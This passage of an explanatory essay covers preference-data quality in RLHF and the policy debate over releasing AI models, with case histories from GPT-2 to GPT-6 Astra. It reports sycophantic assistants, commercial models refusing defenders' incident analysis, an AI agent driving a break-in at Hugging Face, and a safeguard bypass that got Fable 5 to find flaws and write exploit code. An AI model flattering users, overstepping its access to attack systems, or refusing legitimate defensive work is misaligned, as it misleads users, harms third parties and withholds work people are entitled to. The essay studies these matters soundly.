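In another set of interviews, reported in HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a worker called "Alice" said that only careless workers get caught using chatbots, because a chatbot can avoid its usual habits if asked. She argued that companies wanting quality data should offer quality contracts. That is a reason to test better contracts, but one worker's account can't show that they would solve the problem.

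Chatbot use is probably harder to detect in a preference comparison than in a written paragraph. A worker can paste both answers into a chatbot, ask which is better and click on the result, leaving no prose for a reviewer to inspect. If many workers use the same chatbot, its biases enter the data as systematic error. Developers already train on models' judgements deliberately, so such labels aren't necessarily worthless, but they don't provide an independent human check. Warnings that models "collapse" when trained on their own output describe a more extreme situation, and the computer scientist Mark Lee told the same interviewers that even 10% human data can prevent collapse.

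### Differences between people and countries

The group a developer recruits can change the data, even when all the annotators are attentive. Suppose 80% of people in one country prefer answer A, but only 20% in another do. Hiring equal numbers from each gives an even split and no reward gap. Hiring three people from the first country for every one from the second raises the share preferring A to 65% and creates a reward gap of 0.619 in A's favour.

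The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, links the backgrounds and stated values of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their ratings of 21 language models' answers in 8,011 live conversations. Participants chose what to ask, which makes the conversations more realistic but the ratings harder to compare. If one group likes a model more than another group does, the groups may have different tastes or may have asked about different things.

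A larger study by Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues in 2025 sampled 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied considerably more than the answers of 21 language models. Recruiting a representative group of annotators therefore isn't enough, because if both answers express nearly the same view, an annotator with a different one can't record it. The researchers developed a way to generate more varied answers and used it to collect almost 200,000 comparisons, which they released as the Community Alignment dataset.

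### Answers that agree with the user

Raters may also share a taste that the developer doesn't want. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that five AI assistants were sycophantic, meaning they tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma's team looked for a cause in existing preference data and found that annotators were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views.

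That finding alone doesn't prove the annotators were wrong, since users are often right and a good answer will then agree with them. Stronger evidence came from Sharma and colleagues, who found that both people and reward models sometimes chose a persuasively written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

Itai Shapira and colleagues later worked out mathematically how reinforcement learning can amplify such a bias. Roughly, if the answers a model already produces tend to score higher when they endorse a user's belief, further training makes endorsement more common. Even a slight preference among annotators for answers that agree with the user is enough to start this.

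In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that agreed with users too readily. IBTimes Australia reports that contractors on an OpenAI project called Lily now read real ChatGPT conversations and score, among other things, whether the replies are too sycophantic. Asking raters about sycophancy directly should help with obvious cases, but it will help less when the rater doesn't know that the user is wrong.

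### One label or several

These results make it hard to treat agreement between annotators as proof of quality. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They argue that annotation should follow the same steps as measurement in the social sciences. A team defines the concept, designs instructions to capture it, applies them, and checks whether the results are reliable (repeating the annotation gives the same answer) and valid (the answer reflects the intended concept). If annotators all misread an instruction in the same way, they will agree with each other, but their labels won't be valid.

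Harvey and colleagues trace annotation problems to error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity, which call for different remedies. If someone marks a joke as abusive, they may have clicked the wrong button, or the instructions may never have defined abuse. The joke may depend on missing context. The annotator may also find it offensive, perhaps because it targets their own group. The annotator can correct a wrong click, but the team has to rewrite unclear instructions, and training won't remove differences in what annotators find offensive.

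In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers and argue that researchers too often treat disagreement among annotators as noise when it contains information about people's values and experiences. For example, they cite evidence that annotators are more likely to flag hate speech against their own racial group. They also argue that workers hide honest disagreement to avoid losing pay, which fits what Miceli and Posada heard in interviews. If so, fear of losing pay keeps some disagreement out of the data, and a majority vote then discards the rest.

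Using a single label settled by an expert or a small panel is easiest to justify when a question has a right answer. In the emissions study, one of the suggested figures was correct, but annotators needed to know two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity to see why. Only 21% judged it correctly. The experts' label was more useful than the full set of votes, which would have recorded a common misunderstanding, or a majority vote, which would have given the wrong answer.

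Developers also need decisions, because a content filter has to either block a post or let it through, and people comparing two models need to give both the same test. Munir and colleagues are right that a single label can hide whose judgement prevailed, but keeping every opinion doesn't remove the need to choose. A sensible compromise is to keep the individual votes, have someone adjudicate where the task needs one answer, and record who decided and why. This costs more than either approach alone, but it lets later researchers separate mistakes from differences in values.

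### Could distress change what raters prefer?

Most research on how annotators differ looks at fairly stable characteristics, such as nationality or political views. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that the same person may also judge differently after sustained stress or exposure to disturbing material. They suggest that distressed raters might favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, and that a model could learn this style from their ratings.

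Their calculation uses the systematic error described earlier. If f is the share of comparisons that raters make under strain and δ is the resulting change in their chance of choosing a comforting answer, the overall rate of choosing comforting answers changes by f × δ. In the earlier example, where f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, this change produces a reward gap of about 0.12. Reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength λ for departing from the starting model then multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by exp(0.12/λ), which is about 1.13 when λ is 1 and 3.3 when λ is 0.1.

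Raters at one vendor often share schedules, managers and material, so their judgements may move together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a hypothetical example in which 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1. The standard formula for clustered samples divides 1,000 by 1 + (200 - 1) × 0.1, which leaves the equivalent of about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average bias harder to estimate but doesn't increase it. Nobody has measured the actual correlation among preference raters.

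They present this as a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they say that direct evidence about preference ranking is limited. They predict that affected models would be especially comforting when users describe trauma or loneliness, but not in response to neutral questions. Outsiders can test this, but a positive result would be hard to interpret, because a developer might have instructed calm raters to reward empathy in those conversations.

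Another prediction is that the more distressing content raters see over time, the more strongly they come to prefer validating answers. Testing this requires each rater's work history, which only the developer or vendor is likely to have. Even with that history, a simple correlation could mislead, because raters who have seen more distressing content may also be getting different tasks.

No public experiment seems to link data workers' conditions to the behaviour of a deployed frontier model. Beck and colleagues and Schroeder and colleagues varied the conditions but measured only the effect on labels. Sharma and colleagues connected preferences to models' behaviour but did not vary working conditions. A developer could study both steps together by randomly giving some raters shorter shifts or paid breaks, training separate models on each group's comparisons, and testing both on the same prompts.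 University researchers could do this with a small open-weight model, but only the developer of a commercial model could repeat it with that model's data and training methods.

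## Arguments about who should get access to a model, and when

Researchers need a model's weights to run training experiments on it, and so does anyone who wants to remove its refusals. Arguments about release mostly concern cases like this, where the same access serves both useful work and misuse. Two papers that SoLaR's organisers cite give early reasons for caution.

### Two early warnings

In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues objected to training ever larger models on ever more web text. Training takes money and electricity, and the people most exposed to climate change are often the least likely to get a good model in their own language. More text doesn't guarantee more varied views, because some groups post far more than others. For example, OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, where about two-thirds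 of American users were men, according to a 2016 survey.

Bender and colleagues also criticised "documentation debt", which builds up when developers collect data without recording what is in it, until there is too much to describe. They advised developers to budget for documentation and collect no more than they could document. A developer that doesn't know what went into a model can't tell users much about where it will fail. This case for documentation doesn't depend on the paper's disputed claim that a language model strings words together without reference to meaning.

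Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued in "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" (2022) that a developer can forecast a model's average error at predicting text from its size, data and computing power, but can't forecast individual skills nearly as well. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%.

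Some of this abruptness comes from the scoring, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 60% to 95%, its chance of getting all three digits of an answer right rises from 22% to 86%. Ganguli's other point, which doesn't depend on sudden jumps, is that a developer can't list every use of a language model in advance because people can type anything into it. His team asked a language model to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, a job nobody had designed it for, and found racial disparities like those of COMPAS, a program that some American courts use.

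Tests before release can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can rarely show that it has none. This is a reason to release slowly and watch what happens, and also to let many outsiders examine the model, since they will try things the developer didn't think of.

### Six levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) uses releases from 2018 to 2022 to define six levels of access to a model, instead of only "open" and "closed".

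| Level | What outsiders get | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Only what the developer announces | The developer keeps full control | Nobody else can study the model |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system, or stronger versions, over time | Time to watch for misuse and do research | Outsiders have to wait, and weights may leak early |
| Hosted | A chat window or similar interface | People without technical skills can use it, and the developer can withdraw it | Research is mostly limited to prompts and answers |
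| Cloud or API | A connection for other software, sometimes with fine-tuning | More research, with tracking and limits on use | Outsiders still can't inspect the weights |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not all the data or code | Thorough research and local use | The developer can't track misuse, and users can disable safeguards |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | Anyone can audit the whole system | Controls are hard to enforce, and people can build dangerous versions |

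DeepMind kept its Gopher model fully closed, while the more than 1,000 researchers who built BLOOM released everything. OpenAI released four sizes of GPT-2 in stages over nine months. A developer can also limit hosted, API or downloadable access to people it approves.

Requiring approval to download a model is a weak control, because approved recipients can pass the files on. If 200 approved people each have an independent 1% chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak is 87%. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before publishing the weights, but Solaiman reports that they leaked after 12 days.

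A model's level is also a poor guide to how many people will use it. Solaiman's *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes availability from accessibility. An open-weight model may be useless to someone without enough computing power, while a closed one with a simple chat window can reach a mass audience, including criminals. Anyone has been able to download Moonshot's Kimi K3 since July 2026, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it, according to Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). *Beyond Release* (2025) examines how the scale of access affects a developer's ability to manage risks. A closed model with hundreds of millions of users may therefore need more scrutiny than an open one that few people can run.

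### Structured access and the power it gives developers

Toby Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that developers can't control a model's use well by choosing which information to publish. A model is a file that people can copy, but a developer can also let people use it as a tool without giving them the file. For example, Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output published their chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Anyone who found replacement code online could use the model without restrictions, while people who couldn't find it were unable to use the model at all.

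Structured access requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who can use a model and for what. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or turn away customers who plan to use it that way. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from bypassing use controls by retraining the model or building a copy. Both kinds of control are much easier to apply when the model stays on the developer's servers.

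One objection is that controlling access gives a lot of power to a few companies that profit from selling it. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, as they do for shops that sell alcohol. He also doubts that wide distribution spreads power, because a person who downloads a model can use it but gains no say over how others use it. Some tools, such as workplace surveillance software, mainly help people who already have authority, since an employee can't simply start monitoring the boss.

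These replies are only partly convincing. Until governments create such rules, the developer decides. Shevlane is right that downloading a model doesn't give anyone collective control over it, but he undervalues being able to use a model without a company's permission. After an AI agent broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis on their own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, as Commey recounts. Safeguards can therefore obstruct defenders in an emergency, though one incident doesn't show how often they do. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted local model as a fallback.

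### Measuring marginal risk

A release matters less if people can already do the same harm without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. One of the cases they worked through was the use of open models to find security flaws in software:

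1. Identify the threat and who poses it. Hackers, from individuals to governments, might use a model to find flaws automatically.
2. Describe the risk without open models. Attackers already had automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. They also needed only one flaw, while defenders had to protect against all of them.
3. Describe existing defences. Companies use several layers of security so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, and they pay outsiders to report flaws.
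4. Look for evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious users who had succeeded with an open model. The developer of a closed model might not have stopped them anyway, because an attacker's search for flaws looks much like a defender's.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against any new risk. Researchers had already used language models to make a popular fuzzer test more code.
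6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically.

They judged the marginal risk to be low. The same steps led to the opposite conclusion for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models let non-experts produce such images of a particular person, many of these models ran on a phone or laptop, and people had already been harmed.

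The framework's result for cybersecurity is out of date. OpenAI's investigation found that one of its internal models was the main driver of the Hugging Face break-in, so the assumptions in step 6 need fresh evidence. The framework is still useful because it shows which assumptions to check again. Kapoor and colleagues also applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They noted that this didn't make the six studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk. They also acknowledged that the framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

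### Small steps that nobody can undo

A series of releases can each pass a marginal-risk test and still add up to a large increase in danger, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, citing the International AI Safety Report 2026. This can happen because the test compares each new model only with the models already available, and each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each of ten releases makes some kind of attack 5% more likely to succeed than it was with the models already available, together they raise the success rate by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

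Developers could deal with this by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point. Tse and colleagues recommend regular reviews of the cumulative trend. Benefits can compound too, so the fact that risks add up doesn't by itself show that a series of releases does more harm than good.

A stronger reason for caution is that releasing weights is irreversible. A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so waiting keeps both options open. Waiting is most valuable when the developer expects to learn something soon, such as whether defenders have fixed the flaws that a model can find. It is worth little if nobody uses the time, and people go without the model's benefits in the meantime. The developer may also lose control of the timing if someone steals the weights or a rival publishes a similar model.

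In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) recommended against unrestricted release of the most capable models and proposed staged release and gated access to keep many of the benefits of openness. Their analysis of cyberattacks was among those that Kapoor and colleagues found incomplete. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, but Seger and colleagues were largely concerned with models that didn't exist yet, so nobody could have shown that those models caused harm. Their disagreement with Kapoor and colleagues was partly about how much evidence a developer needs before withholding a model.

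### What openness is supposed to achieve

Outsiders who have a model's weights can study its internal workings, check the developer's claims and repeat an experiment after a hosted version is no longer available. But the weights alone don't reveal the training data or how the developer treated the people who labelled it. Shevlane suggests that developers could run researchers' analysis tools on a closed model and send back the results. This would preserve some outside inspection, but only while the developer cooperated.

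Open weights also make it cheaper to compete. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of chip time, or about $6 million at early 2024 rental prices. A company that downloads the models avoids that cost but still has to buy or rent chips in a highly concentrated market. Foster (2025) reports in *Openness in AI and downstream governance* that some critics call corporate openness "open washing" because it looks generous while strengthening the leading companies. Foster also sees it as a market strategy, but thinks others may still get useful technology from the rivalry between those companies. The competition argument therefore seems stronger for companies that build products on existing models than for those that want to train their own.

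Local control is the benefit of open weights that is hardest to match with hosted access. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, and developers can adapt one to a language that large companies neglect. Many of these uses may not need the most capable models, so local control is a weaker argument for releasing those models. However, the Hugging Face incident shows that defenders sometimes do need a strong model.

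### Who withholding delays

Withholding a model delays only the people who can't get something similar elsewhere. Commey uses this point to build a mathematical model of release with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can steal a model, train a copy on its outputs or use a foreign one. Opportunists misuse whatever is easy to get. Defenders, such as the maintainers of open-source software, often lack the adversaries' resources.

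Suppose that without a release, a group finds substitutes at a constant rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that it still has no substitute after t years is exp(-λt). Compared with withholding, an immediate release therefore adds this much expected capability at that date:

gain = q × exp(-λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group. With q = 1 for both groups, the gains after one year could look like this:

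| Case | Adversaries' average wait | Defenders' average wait | Adversaries' gain from release | Defenders' gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay helps | 5 years | 8 months | 0.819 | 0.223 |
| Delay harms | 6 months | 2 years | 0.135 | 0.607 |

The labels rest on the assumption that a unit of capability does as much harm in adversaries' hands as it does good in defenders' hands, and they leave out everyone else. On that basis, release causes a net loss of 0.596 in the first case and a net gain of 0.472 in the second.

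Other assumptions can reverse the second result. If the model is five times as useful to adversaries, their gain rises to 0.677, slightly more than the defenders'. Few opportunists have a substitute, so a release gives them almost the full benefit of the model. If they would do more than 0.472 units of harm with it, withholding is better overall, even though it holds back defenders more than sophisticated adversaries.

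A developer can try to avoid this trade-off by giving selected defenders the model first. They get a head start only if they install working protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at rate λ, and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 - exp(-(μ + λ)τ))

With a one-year window, defenders who need five months on average have a 70% chance of success against adversaries who need about a year. Defenders who need two years have only an 11% chance against adversaries who need three months, and a longer window would barely help. Even a successful head start protects only the systems that the selected defenders look after, so a small hospital outside the programme gains nothing from a patch that only large companies have installed.

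Commey then compares the overall effects of four policies across 2,048 combinations of inputs. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window followed by open release in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. The inputs are illustrative, so these percentages aren't probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access's share rose from 7.7% with the narrowest ranges of inputs to 32.3% with the widest. Commey also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, although a single leak could supply both on the same day.

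Commey's model is more useful for showing which facts matter than for choosing a policy. For example, it shows that safeguards on open models can be worthwhile if they deter enough casual misuse to outweigh the trouble they cause legitimate users. This holds even though experts can remove the safeguards, which is a common reason for dismissing them. Deciding whether safeguards are worthwhile for a particular open model requires measuring both the misuse they deter and the trouble they cause.

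### Proposals for tiered release

Two proposals from 2026 turn these arguments into rules. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) divides models into three tiers. Models for learning would have limited abilities and could have open weights. Models for research and development would require registration and monitoring, both stricter for more capable models. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and the weights would stay private.

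Toh and Jain want independent bodies to define and oversee the access tiers. Assessors would look at a model's capability, autonomy, intended field, purpose and safety record, then assign the highest tier that any of these indicates. A model with fairly modest capabilities could therefore be placed in a restricted tier if it can act for long periods without human checks.

Tse and colleagues, who work at the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, use three zones to decide how a model should be released. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, it releases the model in stages, hosts it or limits access to vetted users. In the red zone, it suspends the release. They set stricter limits for open weights than for hosted models because they consider what a well-resourced attacker could turn the model into, as well as how it behaves on release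 day.

Their example of a staged release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, which security partners tested before Z.AI offered wider access and finally published the weights. The example shows that a developer of open-weight models was willing to wait, but a company's account of its own release isn't independent evidence that the process worked. After the wait, Toh and Jain would still keep frontier weights private, while Tse and colleagues would allow publication if the remaining risk is acceptable even after people modify the model.

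Both schemes depend on wide participation. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. For risky models with clear scientific value, they suggest letting verified researchers download them, similar to the access UK Biobank gives to medical data. That would reduce the number of people who could leak a model, but a leak would still be permanent.

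Deciding how the tiers should change over time is also hard. If "frontier" means close to the best model in the world, a restricted model will drop to a lower tier as better ones appear, even though its capabilities haven't changed. Marginal-risk reasoning supports the move to a lower tier when similar models are already public. If they aren't, the developer would be relaxing its rules only because its own newer models are better.

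### Disagreements about facts and about values

Many of these disputes are about facts, and better records could settle much of the disagreement. People disagree about how quickly attackers find substitutes and how long defenders take to install a fix. Commey lists both among six quantities that a release decision needs and that nobody has measured. People also disagree about how often safeguards block legitimate work, how easily users can remove those safeguards, and whether outside inspectors find serious flaws that developers miss.

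People who agreed on all those facts would still disagree about values. They can differ on how to weigh a small chance of disaster against nearly certain everyday benefits. Some object to a private company deciding what everyone else can use, even if it decides well. People also disagree about whether developers are responsible for what strangers do with their models. Solaiman cites a survey in which language technology researchers split about evenly on that question.

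Commey's choice of discount rate is a value judgement, although it can look like a technical setting. The model discounts the future at a rate of 0.35 a year, so ongoing harm ten years from now counts for about 3% as much as the same harm today. It adds a separate one-off penalty for irreversible losses. Someone who cares more about the distant future would choose a lower rate, and might prefer a different release policy even if they agreed with all of Commey's assumptions about attackers and defenders.

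## Case histories of release decisions from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

Past releases offer some evidence on how quickly outsiders copy a withheld model and what a developer learns by waiting. GPT-2's release is unusually well documented publicly because OpenAI explained its reasoning at each step.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version less than a tenth of that size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave the reason as concern about people using such models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could build their own copy, but hoped that few would at first, leaving time for discussion.

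It then began the staged release that it later described in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Concern about misuse, and doubt about its own decision |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
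| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

Four research institutions got the full GPT-2 model before the public did. Cornell University studied whether people believed its output, and the Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect the model's text after the model had further training.

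In one Cornell study, 72% of a group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist probably would, so the result doesn't describe GPT-2's average output. OpenAI said in August that such findings made it more cautious. By November, Cornell had also compared different sizes of the model, and readers gave the 355-million, 774-million and 1.5-billion-parameter versions credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The full model scored only 0.19 higher than the 774-million version released in August, which OpenAI took as a reason to release it, but 0.84 higher than the 355-million version released in May.

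The Middlebury researchers trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Their work showed that extremists could do this, though not that any had. Detection was also hard. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used alone. If 100 of 10,000 articles were machine-written and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of the human ones, it would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human ones, so only 16% of the flagged articles would be machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy on both kinds, the figure would be 91%.

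Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported that OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no cases of it, and it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. People could run the smaller versions on their own computers without leaving usage records with OpenAI, so its failure to find misuse is weaker evidence than it would be for a hosted chatbot.

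### Was the caution unnecessary?

Many researchers thought at the time that OpenAI should open-source GPT-2. Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that societies should restrict technologies that destroy things, such as nuclear weapons, but publicise technologies that deceive. He argued that people learned to doubt photographs because everyone knew about Photoshop. Zhang also pointed to flaws in GPT-2's best-known sample, in which unicorns named for their single horn have four horns. He later added a correction saying that GPT-2's unselected output was closer to the showcased stories than he had thought.

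Zhang's argument works better for a faked photograph than for spam, which can do damage through volume even when most people recognise it. The Gradient's reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Zhang conceded that a short delay might be sensible and suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date. A fixed date would have reassured researchers but made it harder for OpenAI to act on anything its partners discovered.

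Other critics focused on cost and evidence. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published on the site of the teaching group fast.ai, estimated that training a copy would cost about $50,000, or perhaps double that, which was too much for a bored teenager but trivial for a government. The digital rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without a rigorous assessment to support them. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had also released a similar model, Grover, in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

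The cost estimate was about right. In August 2019, two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, which they said had taken about $50,000 worth of computing. A model much like the one OpenAI was withholding was public for more than two months before OpenAI released its own. Nobody noticed a wave of machine-written propaganda in that time, which is better evidence for the critics than anything that happened while the large models were private. The evidence is still limited, because fewer people knew about the copy and two months may be too short for criminals to build a business using it.

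Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later a co-founder of Anthropic, looked back on the decision five years afterwards. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports his view that well-founded forecasts of AI harms eventually come true, but that people have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how severely. By then, training a model comparable to GPT-2 cost around $20.

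### LLaMA's leak and gpt-oss

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. To prevent misuse, it offered the weights only to applicants it approved case by case, for non-commercial research. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and Meta lost control over who had the model.

Within weeks of the leak, volunteers had LLaMA running on laptops, and researchers at Stanford had adapted the smallest version into an instruction-following model, Alpaca, for less than $600. In June, two US senators asked Mark Zuckerberg how Meta had assessed the risks. In July, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 and allowed most companies to use them commercially. The leak had shown that there was demand, but Meta might have released the Llama 2 weights without it.

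LLaMA is also a poor test of restricted access, since the restriction lasted about a week. The case mainly confirms that requiring approval for access is a weak control once the developer sends out the files.

OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, on 5 August 2025. Anyone could download both sizes, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that same day. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had postponed the release for more safety tests because the company could not take the weights back once they were out. As a precaution, OpenAI also tested a copy it had deliberately retrained for dangerous tasks. The company had been able to learn from each public version of GPT-2 before releasing the next, but with gpt-oss it had to rely on its pre-release tests having covered the right dangers.

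### Claude Mythos and the Fable versions

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model's system card attributed the decision to a large increase in capabilities, and Anthropic planned to apply what it learned to later releases. The main worry was cybersecurity, because Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws that the developers didn't know about, and an attacker could use it to look for the same flaws.

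Access went to participants in a defensive programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. The programme included 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, among them Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

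This is the defender-first window that Commey modelled, so its value depends on the number of flaws fixed in time rather than the number found. Finding thousands quickly could even leave a small team of volunteers with more than it can handle.

On 9 June, Anthropic released the same model under two names. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, such as infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). When smaller AI systems called classifiers flagged a request to Fable 5 as risky, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered it instead.

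Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that at least 95% of Fable sessions ran without being passed to the older model, and accepted that it would block some harmless requests at first. The 95% figure doesn't show how accurate the classifiers were. If the full 5% were passed on, that would be 50,000 of every million sessions. If 1,000 of those came from attackers, the other 49,000, or 98%, would have come from innocent users.

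### Eighteen days of export controls

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government's letter didn't explain its concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic learned that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic argued that one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.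 It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, provided the process was transparent and set out in law.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that many less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This comparison measures marginal risk directly and is fairly persuasive about the bypass in Amazon's report. But Anthropic had a strong interest in the result, and the test couldn't rule out a worse bypass that nobody had found.

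Anthropic also explained why a bypass could be harmless. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A bypass that only gets requests within that margin through unlocks only routine work. A "universal" bypass, which would open up a whole class of harmful behaviour, is much more serious, and testers hadn't found one. Anthropic and its partners proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily others can find it.

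The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) notes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had also been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the classifier also flagged ordinary coding and debugging more often. Some users complained that Fable 5 had got worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

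Anthropic could change the safeguards for everyone at once because it still ran the model. Tse and colleagues point out that with open weights, a fix works only where other developers choose to install it. Anthropic's control over the model also let a government switch off the product worldwide in an evening. Any hospital or company that depends on a hosted model faces this risk.

Anthropic has continued to pair a restricted model with a public one. By November 2026, vetted security teams and life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.2, which cost about two-thirds less than Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the public version still passes many cybersecurity and biology questions to less capable models.

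Anthropic's own results also show how quickly a restricted capability can reach cheaper models. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5, which the company recommends for most everyday work, beat the restricted Mythos 5.1 on one protein design test and two cybersecurity tests, scoring 67.6% against 61.7% on one of the latter. Safeguards are now the main barrier keeping these skills from the public, since models with similar abilities are already in general use.

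### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI's release sequence for GPT-6 Astra was much shorter than for GPT-2. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level, and said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

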